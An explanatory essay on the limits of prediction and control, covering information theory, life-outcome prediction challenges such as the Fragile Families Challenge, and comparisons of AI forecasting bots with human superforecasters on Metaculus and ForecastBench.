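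In their simplest example, the system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping a random bit gives another random bit, so a controller that can't observe the state can't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that can observe it flips the 1s and leaves the 0s, so the system always ends in state 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller also had an action that reset the system to 0 from either state, it wouldn't need to observe the state at all. Similarly, a hospital that sterilises its instruments with steam doesn't have to identify the germs on them. Powerful actions can therefore replace information and some of the intelligence needed to interpret it.

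Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give an intuitive reason for the bound. Observation helps a closed-loop controller only by narrowing the range of possible states. After observing, the controller is in the same position as a blind controller facing that narrower range.

A controller can reduce entropy without achieving its goal. One that reliably steers a ship onto the rocks, for example, removes a lot of uncertainty about where the ship will end up. Touchette and Lloyd treat reducing entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

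A few bits of observation can add many more bits of optimisation, measured by how well an agent can steer the outcome towards a randomly chosen goal. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, had conjectured that observing N more bits could add at most N bits of optimisation, but he then found that this was false. Suppose a random 50-bit password locks a channel that can carry a million bits. An agent that doesn't know the password has to guess it, and on average can control about a billionth of a bit of the outcome. An agent that observes the 50 bits of the password can control the full million.

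This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because their blind baseline covers every starting distribution, including one where the password is already certain. The password example also requires that somebody built the lock and that the agent knows the lock exists and what lies behind it.

Observing k bits can multiply an agent's probability of success by at most 2^k. An agent that can't see an observation with 2^k possible values can pick one at random and act as if it were correct. The guess will be right once in 2^k times, so this agent succeeds at least 1/2^k as often as one that sees the observation. A thief with one try at a four-digit code succeeds one time in 10,000, and learning the code, which is about 13.3 bits, makes success certain. If each bit doubles the thief's chances, the first raises them by only a hundredth of a percentage point, while the last raises them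 from 50% to 100%. Once the thief knows the code, more information about it doesn't help.

So some bits are far more valuable than others. Much of the return to intelligence may come from knowing which bits to look for, and none of these theorems measures that.

### Falling returns from more data

If free information could do harm, an agent might have reason to stay ignorant. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. An agent that will see an observation before it acts can plan the best action for each thing that it might see. One possible plan is to ignore the observation and do whatever looks best now, so the best plan must be at least as good as that:

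E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)] ≥ max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action, o an observation and U the agent's utility. Good's theorem assumes that observing uses no resources and has no side effects, and that the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The guarantee holds on average, so any one observation can still mislead. It can fail in contests, because rivals may behave differently once they know what the agent has seen.

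More data can still be useless if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 70% of the time, and you think both equally likely. If you only have to call the next toss, you should say heads either way, so a thousand practice tosses wouldn't help you. They would help Kelly's gambler, because he should stake 20% of his wealth if the chance of heads is 60% and 40% if it is 70%. If he doesn't know which is right, staking 30% gives him an average growth rate of 0.066 bits per toss. Knowing raises it to 0.074.

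Even when data do matter, each extra observation usually adds less than the one before. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. Suppose researchers are testing a drug by comparing a treated group with an untreated one, and want an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two groups. With n people in each group, and an effect of d standard deviations, this works out at

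n ≈ 16 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group. Detecting an effect of a tenth takes 1,600 per group, and an effect of a hundredth takes 160,000. Even a trial that enrolled everyone on Earth, about four billion people per group, couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.00006 standard deviations. Each quadrupling of the sample adds only about one bit of information about the size of the effect.

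Intelligence can partly make up for missing data here. If the researchers measure each patient before treatment, and that measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the final one, adjusting for it removes 81% of the variance and cuts the required sample to about a fifth. The inverse-square rule still applies to the remaining variance. Gathering new data also takes time and money, which analysis cannot supply.

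More data of the same kind sometimes can't help. In *The Structure of Opacity*, rfarell (2025) describes questions that even a superintelligence couldn't answer, for example because nobody measured the relevant information, something destroyed it, or many different histories would have left the same evidence. Suppose that people who take a vitamin live longer, but that healthier people are also more likely to take vitamins. A billion more medical records would give a very precise estimate of the difference in lifespan without revealing whether the vitamin caused any of it. A clever analyst might notice that a factory fire once cut off the supply in one region and compare lifespans there, but the answer would then come from different data.

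### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a far superior mind could extract a great deal from very little data. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about a month and a half they transmit roughly four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out most of that universe's mechanics. Its inhabitants think very slowly and don't realise how much people on Earth have learned about them.

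Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He added that it might guess relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

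He accepts a theoretical limit, which is that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that people wrongly assume this limit is close to what humans achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates on all the evidence.

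The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames don't contain the necessary evidence. He agrees that an observer would learn a great deal from the first few. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its surface moves suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. Returns then fall quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

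Arithmetic supports titotal on both points. At 30 frames a second, an apple in free fall drops about a centimetre further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which a webcam can easily record. But downward acceleration isn't evidence that masses attract each other, because the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship or the ground might pull on everything equally. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the observer has to suppose an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is ten times too low, which doesn't affect his argument.) After ten seconds each would have moved about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze would push on them with several billion times the force.

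General relativity is much further out of reach. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are roughly one part in a billion. An apple falls five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the correction is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel covers about a millimetre. An observer who doesn't already know the strength of gravity would also attribute such a small difference to a slightly different strength of gravity.

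A video frame of an apple has few, if any, bits whose values would differ depending on which theory of physics was true. Nearly all of its bits depend on the apple's colour, the lighting and the noise in the camera. Critics sometimes say that a frame may not have enough bits in total to identify a law of physics, but one uncompressed high-definition frame has about 50 million, and the equations of general relativity are short.

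titotal and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different claims. titotal tests whether the superintelligence would give the right theory a high probability, while Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be considering that theory. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivial for a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every computable theory before it sees any frames. The claim is interesting only if the frames themselves would lead the agent to consider relativity, and titotal's case against that is strong.

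A better reply from Yudkowsky's defenders is that everything in the picture depends on the same physics. Special relativity and quantum mechanics make something like general relativity hard to avoid, so a mind that had worked out the first two would soon think of it. But the observer would have to infer those two theories from the frames, and titotal argues that this is impossible without knowing the temperature, the density of the grass or what holds it upright. He adds that both pictures in his post are computer-generated, and that the software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An observer who inferred either theory from those pictures would be wrong about the world that produced them.

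Yudkowsky's more general point, that human scientists waste most of the information in their data, is probably still right. titotal himself expects that an AI with humanity's existing experimental results could have reached the laws of physics much faster than we did. Those results include centuries of astronomy and experiments that people designed to separate one cause from another. In 1798, for example, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging a rod from a wire inside a box that kept out draughts. A superior mind might have thought of that experiment within minutes of seeing an apple fall, but it would still have needed the equipment to carry it out.

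## How well individual lives can be predicted

A video of a falling apple holds very little evidence about the laws of physics. Social scientists have studied forecasters with much more evidence, who try to predict what will happen to a person from thousands of facts about them.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the best-known attempt to predict individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. The Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. From each child's birth to age nine, researchers interviewed parents, carers, teachers and finally the child. They also visited homes to weigh and measure the children and test their vocabulary and reading. The dataset had 12,942 variables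 on each of 4,242 families.

The organisers picked six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (roughly, persistence), whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Every team built its models from the same data, which included the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back the other outcomes for scoring, so no team could improve its final result by trying different analyses until one fitted. Because so many teams worked on the same problem, nobody could blame a poor result on one researcher's methods.

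The 160 teams that made valid submissions did badly. The organisers scored them with R², which compares their squared errors with those from guessing the average for everybody. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

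An expert chose four variables for a simple regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The model did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of them.

The teams used different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the true outcomes. Averaging the submissions hardly improved accuracy, though it should have if each team had found a different part of the pattern. The teams mostly made their largest errors on the same families.

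A low R² matters less for a rare event such as eviction than for grades. *The InterModel Vigorish*, a paper on measuring accuracy for yes-or-no outcomes, gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6%. Suppose a fifth of families face a 22% risk of eviction and the rest face 2%, for an average of 6%. A forecaster who knew each family's group would have an R² of only 0.11, but a charity that used the forecast to help the riskier fifth would reach nearly three quarters of the families heading for eviction. Eviction forecasts could therefore be useful despite their modest scores. The same reasoning doesn't apply to grades, because they vary across the whole range.

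Poor prediction was not limited to those six outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. For the median outcome, the selected model's R² was 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable.

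Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But predicting height at 15 doesn't require a complex model, since a regression on the child's sex and height percentile at nine also scored 0.62. The predictable outcomes in this study tend to change slowly, so a simple method can predict them by assuming that the future will resemble the past.

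### Why some children surprised everyone

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why grades were so hard to predict. They chose many children whose grades were far above or far below what the Challenge's best algorithm had predicted, and some whose grades were close to its prediction. The lead interviewer for each family didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

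Some of the surprises came from events after age nine, when the data used for the predictions end. Bella (a pseudonym, like Charles below) had a settled early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She began to struggle in class and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him, but in the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he was working in the basement and often playing video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.15.

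Other surprises came from things that the survey could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her grade point average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. Sometimes the survey covered the right subject, but its answer options were too coarse. Hennessey said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

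All of these add to the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues also explain why the learning error is likely to be large. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, the number of combinations would have nearly 3,900 digits, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Recording more about each family would lower the irreducible error but could make learning even harder.

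Greater intelligence could reduce the learning error, because a forecaster who already knows a lot about how children grow up needs fewer cases to find the pattern. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts have the knowledge to pick out the few variables that matter. But this doesn't show what a much more intelligent forecaster could work out from everything else people have recorded about childhood.

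The interviews can suggest causes of the error, but they can't show how much came from each source because the children were not a random sample. Families asked about a bad year can also usually find a reason for it. Many children keep their grades up after losing a parent, so a survey that recorded every bereavement might improve the predictions only slightly. The interviewers found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have helped much.

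### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this unpredictable. They separate error that more knowledge could in principle remove from randomness that no amount of knowledge could remove. The first kind includes error from using the wrong model, leaving out inputs, and measuring inputs or outcomes badly. We could observe the randomness on its own only after removing every other kind of error, and we could never be sure that we had. They conclude that nobody can know how close present methods are to the best possible accuracy, and add that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

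The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Lundberg and colleagues already define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of variables, and say that changing the task can lower it. But they expect low predictability to be normal for forecasts from long-running surveys, except over very short periods or where an outcome mostly repeats its own past. Yan and Rahal think it's too early to say.

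Yan and Rahal are right that a series of poor scores doesn't establish a ceiling on predictability. But their argument gives no reason to think the ceiling is high. It also goes too far if it implies that we can learn nothing about the ceiling, because researchers can sometimes estimate how much chance contributes by studying the process that produces the outcome, as a group working on Dutch births has done.

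### Richer records and stronger models

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer, a 2024 challenge in which 147 participants used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset was a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other was the Dutch government's registers, which cover income, work, education, housing and family ties for about six million people in the age group. The organisers scored entries with F1, a kind of average of two proportions: the share of people predicted to have a child who had one, and the share of people who had a child who were predicted to. A perfect score is 1.

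| Prediction based on | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts, such as age and partnership | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child, and when | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Transformer, or fine-tuned language model | | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The best model in both halves was an ensemble of decision trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small flow charts, each correcting the errors of those before it. Two newer approaches to the registers did slightly worse. One was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and the other was a language model that the team had trained further on written accounts of people's lives.

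Asking people whether they wanted a child improved predictions of births far more than changing the model did. A regression on the answers beat 62% of the survey models. Births were more common in the survey sample than in the register data, which inflates the survey models' F1. When Sivak and colleagues removed this difference, the best survey model still scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the register model, which used millions of records. On the register data, the score barely improved after the first 100,000 people. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so the registers contained some information that the survey lacked.

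To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and biological chance determine who has a child. Couples who want a baby conceive in a random month, some pregnancies fail, and some contraception fails, so even a forecaster who knows everyone's intentions makes mistakes. The range in the table depends on whether failed contraception accounts for 1% or 17% of births. The real ceiling for forecasts from these data is probably lower, because the simulated people never change their minds or split up. A forecaster with medical records might exceed the simulated ceiling, because some of what the simulation treats as chance, such as how easily a couple conceives, is partly measurable. Either way, the best models fell well short of the ceiling, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

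The strongest claims for a better model are those made for life2vec. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) turned the Danish registers from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of dated events for each person, such as diagnoses, pay rises and house moves. They trained a transformer on the sequences and used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. The model scored 0.41 on a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the alternatives, which ranged from life tables to older neural networks. An ordinary correlation of 0.41 would account for about 17% of the variance, close to the best result for grades in the Challenge, although deaths and grades are too different for a strict comparison.

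Savcisens and colleagues present their results as evidence that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data. They also used life2vec to predict answers to four personality questions. It outperformed an older kind of network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. They credit much of the model's versatility to the dataset.

Language models can bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a 24-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on survey records written out as sentences. A transformer trained from scratch needs far more records than most surveys have, and the earlier training on text is meant to make up for the shortage. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) uses a similar approach to predict a worker's next occupation. It did better than all earlier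 models, though that task requires predicting only one step ahead.

In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues used a language model to predict births from the Dutch registers. It beat a simple demographic benchmark and improved when given the predictions of a tree-based model, which had therefore captured information in the same records that the language model had missed.

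A better model can also use evidence that older methods couldn't. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The essays had been in an archive for decades, but a regression can't use raw text, so predicting from them took a more capable model. This result is probably a better guide to what a far more capable model would gain than the rankings in the Challenge or PreFer, where most entrants used similar methods on the same tables.

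### Hit songs and retweets

Nobody can rerun Bella's childhood to see how much it would vary, but researchers have run this kind of test on the popularity of songs. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, who later led the Fragile Families Challenge, published an experiment with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which about 14,000 people visited a website offering 48 songs by little-known bands. Visitors could listen to the songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

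The eight worlds began with the same songs and drew listeners at random from the same pool, but they produced different hits. The songs rated best by listeners who couldn't see download counts rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the rest could end up almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th with those listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Small early leads attracted more downloads, which made the leads bigger. The differences between worlds with identical starting conditions are better evidence of a ceiling on prediction than failed models are, because no forecaster, however intelligent, could have predicted each world's ranking from only the songs and the kind of people listening.

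The ceiling applies only to forecasts made before the first download. Anyone who could watch the first few hundred downloads would do much better. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this "peeking" and point out that it's much less useful to somebody deciding what song to write. They tried to predict how widely a Twitter post would spread using only what they could know before it was posted. Their best model explained less than half of the variance, even though their data included how well the same content had done in the past, which is rarely available for songs or films.

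Martin and colleagues also discuss an earlier Twitter study, which explained about a third of the variance for individual posts, though its predictions were almost exactly right on average. They take this as a sign that some of the remaining error is pure chance. This is weak evidence, because a forecaster who knew nothing about how posts differ could also be right on average by predicting the overall average for every post.

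Their simulations are more informative. On an artificial network similar to Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the system could do much better than any real model when all the posts were of similar quality. Even a small error in judging quality greatly lowered the limit on accuracy. If real networks behave like this, a forecaster would gain little from getting somewhat better at judging quality until its judgement was nearly perfect, and then it would gain a great deal.

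### Predicting a life and changing it

None of these studies tested a forecaster far more capable than the others. They compared human teams and the software available to them, usually on data that somebody else had chosen. The 160 teams got similar scores from data on the same 2,121 families, so the ordinary range of skill makes little difference there. A far more capable forecaster might find more in those variables by using its knowledge of the rest of the world. The PreFer results suggest that it would gain more by choosing what to ask, since answers about intentions were more useful for prediction than decades of official records.

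An agent with a goal also doesn't have to predict a whole life in advance. When Charles's grades fell, his mother banned him from the basement, and after that year he got As. She hadn't foreseen the problem, but she could respond once she saw it. The forecasters had to predict, when a child was nine, how six years of chance events would affect him or her, while a parent or a school can respond to each event as it happens. An R² of 0.2 for grades therefore doesn't measure how often a capable agent could get a child through school.

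Accurate predictions can also be useless for changing the outcome. The models in Cantrell and colleagues' study predicted height well, but people can do little to change their height. In the Challenge, the mother's education when the child was born helped to predict grades, but this doesn't show whether a tutor would raise them. Lundberg and colleagues advise officials to pay less attention to a forecast's accuracy and more to whether decisions made with it lead to better outcomes.

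In a later experiment on the music market, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' displayed popularity partway through, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. Most songs kept their false positions, at least for a while, although the very best tended to recover. Nobody could have predicted from the songs alone which of the middling ones would become hits, but someone who controlled the displayed popularity could choose many of them.

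## How well world events can be predicted

The teams that tried to predict children's lives all worked from one fixed dataset. People who forecast elections, wars and oil prices can look for evidence anywhere and change their minds when news arrives, so skill in finding and weighing evidence should matter more. Forecasters have competed on the same questions for years, and AI systems have now joined them.

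### Brier scores and superforecasters

Most forecasting contests use the Brier score or something like it. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

(p − y)²

The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Now let q be the probability of the event given everything the forecaster could have known. The expected score is then

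q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

These terms are again the irreducible error and the learning error. If q is 70%, the best forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 50% or 90% scores 0.25 on average. But because nobody observes q, a score of 0.21 could come from an ideal forecaster of uncertain events or an underconfident forecaster of nearly certain ones. Scores therefore mean little unless the forecasters answered the same questions.

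The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about two decades of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers began recruiting thousands of volunteers for a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. The most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead in later years. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

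Political events are more predictable than Tetlock's first study alone might suggest, at least for questions that resolve within a year or so. The study could give the impression that such events are close to unpredictable, but many of its questions had longer horizons.

### The claim that people are near the limit

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually. They think AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter so much there, but that few real-world tasks are like chess. In forecasting, they expect that much of the error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,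 particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

A high irreducible error supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only if trained forecasters also have little learning error left. Tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time have a very high irreducible error, yet someone who hasn't noticed the bias can still improve their predictions a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

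### What happened when AI systems competed

The most direct comparisons come from Metaculus, a forecasting website that has set the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI systems, or bots, since 2024. It combines the ten best bots into one team, choosing them by their results on other questions, and combines the professionals into another. If b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

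100 × ln(b / h)

The table shows the average per question with the sign reversed, so that a positive number is a lead for the professionals.

| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
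| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is derived from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. A lead of 20.03 means that when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the professionals typically gave it 61%. A lead of 1.25 corresponds to 50.6%, and a lead of 0.26 to 50.1%.

The gap between the professionals and the bots shrank greatly in about a year, though the last two results can't show which side is better. The professionals still had some advantages, including three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring. They may also have had help from AI, since forecasters already use it for research.

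Metaculus also ran a cleaner test of whether longer reasoning improves forecasts. It gave 65 bots the same prompt but different language models, and entered eight of the models twice, once in a setting that made them reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, it scored 11.3 points and the standard version scored 4.6. All of these bots were weaker than the professional forecasters, so the test shows good returns to extra reasoning below the top human level, but not whether they continue above it.

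Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Earlier that year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

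The human side of the comparison is its weak point, because the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024. Newer systems answer different questions, so the Institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also criticizes the use of old human forecasts, and adds that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really data questions, which suit machines. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its criticism of the old forecasts matches the Institute's own warning. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and does not appear to have published results by early December.

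On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck plays a large part in a contest with only about fifty questions. For example, a bot from the start-up Preseen finished third in the spring Cup and was 40th partway through the summer Cup.

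### Whether forecasters add to the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows its participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of about 36%, so a system could score well just by repeating the market's forecast. The Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen.

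Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculated that a forecaster who copied the price exactly would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The Institute's own test models score a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying the price would beat the median model even when it is given the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of the 527 would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Both did significantly better than the price on an uncorrected test, which Dominus thinks is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

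*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions of outcomes. It is a preprint from Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems. Over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series added about 0.001 nats per question. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats (0.13 bits) in the one round for which their forecasts are public. That is slightly more than Kelly's gambler got per game from a wire that was right 70% of the time.

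The 0.09 nats that superforecasters added to market prices suggest that those prices were not already the best possible forecast, although these results are sometimes read as a sign that prices are close to it. The evidence is thin because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions, and part of the gain may reflect news that arrived after the price was recorded. It is also unclear how far the finding about models applies to the best current systems. Vaticinus found that systems with research tools added somewhat more than plain models, but describes this as a fragile signal.

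Some AI forecasters have made money against the market. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, which would take Kelly's gambler, whose tips are right 70% of the time, about 130 bets. A modest edge is therefore enough if the bettor can find many mispriced bets. Alexander suggests that speed explains much of the profit, because an AI can search hundreds of small markets a week and find mistakes faster than a person could. Bettors who make fortunes also get more attention than those who lose their money.

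### Sport, films and the size of the remaining gain

The strongest numerical evidence that forecasts may not get much better comes from a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, co-written by Daniel Reeves. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for films. Reeves argues that the models may already be close to the best possible, and that most of the remaining error is due to chance. In his August 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than the best humans instead of levelling off near them.

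His main objection is that people design sport to be unpredictable. Nobody would watch "heightball", in which the players line up and the tallest wins. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, and the rules put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field. In such a domain even a large advance in forecasting looks small. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only which side was playing at home improved its predictions by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved on that by another 0.4, half as much as the gain from including who was playing and how good they were. For films, the simple model already included how many screens each film was showing on and how often people searched for it, so it could tell a blockbuster from an obscure film without the market.

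Alexander then compares sport with world events. Prediction markets improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points in sport, whereas Metaculus's professionals improved on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved to No, so answering 33% every time would have gained about 0.03 without reading them. The rest of the difference shows that world events are easier to predict than matches. It doesn't show how much of the professionals' remaining error, about 0.12, a better forecaster could remove, because even an ideal forecaster would score 0.12 if every question had true odds of 86 to 14.

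To estimate where AI might level off, Alexander uses a rough scale based on Metaculus's results, on which GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The Metaculus crowd is at about 25, the best AI forecasters at 30 and the professionals at 35. If AI eventually improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models in the 2010 study, it will reach 56. If it surpasses Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety, by its own generous accounting, surpassed the best forecasters of 2010, it will reach 65.

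These figures depend on another advance as large as past ones being possible, which is the point in dispute. Gains shrink near a ceiling, so an advance made far from it is a poor guide to the size of the next one. The figure of 56 is still useful because it comes from the sceptics' own study. On Alexander's scale, an improvement of 3–6% would put AI further ahead of the professionals than the professionals are ahead of the crowd, even though the percentage sounds negligible. The disagreement is therefore partly about which scale to use.

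Other evidence suggests that forecasters can still reduce their learning error. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, so that roughly 30% of the events given a 30% chance occurred, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Forecasters can learn to correct a bias once they know its direction, so this error isn't due to chance. Alexander also reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. That may be one mistake repeated, because all the questions depend on the same trend.

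### How to tell a ceiling from a crossing

The 2026 results could mean that AI systems are improving past the human level, or that they and the best human forecasters have both reached a limit on how accurately events can be predicted. Scores would be equal at some point in either case, but they would stay equal if both had reached a limit, so parity at a single date can't distinguish the two explanations.

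Alexander expects the trend to settle the question within two years. He estimates that in July 2026 the best AI scores 31 and the professionals 36. If AI keeps gaining 0.9 points a month, the rate he gives, it would match the professionals around the end of 2026 and reach 56 in late 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI scores will level off somewhere in the thirties. That would be stronger evidence for their view if the same models kept improving at other work and if systems built in different ways all stopped at the same level. Otherwise, the systems might only have learned to imitate human forecasters and market prices.

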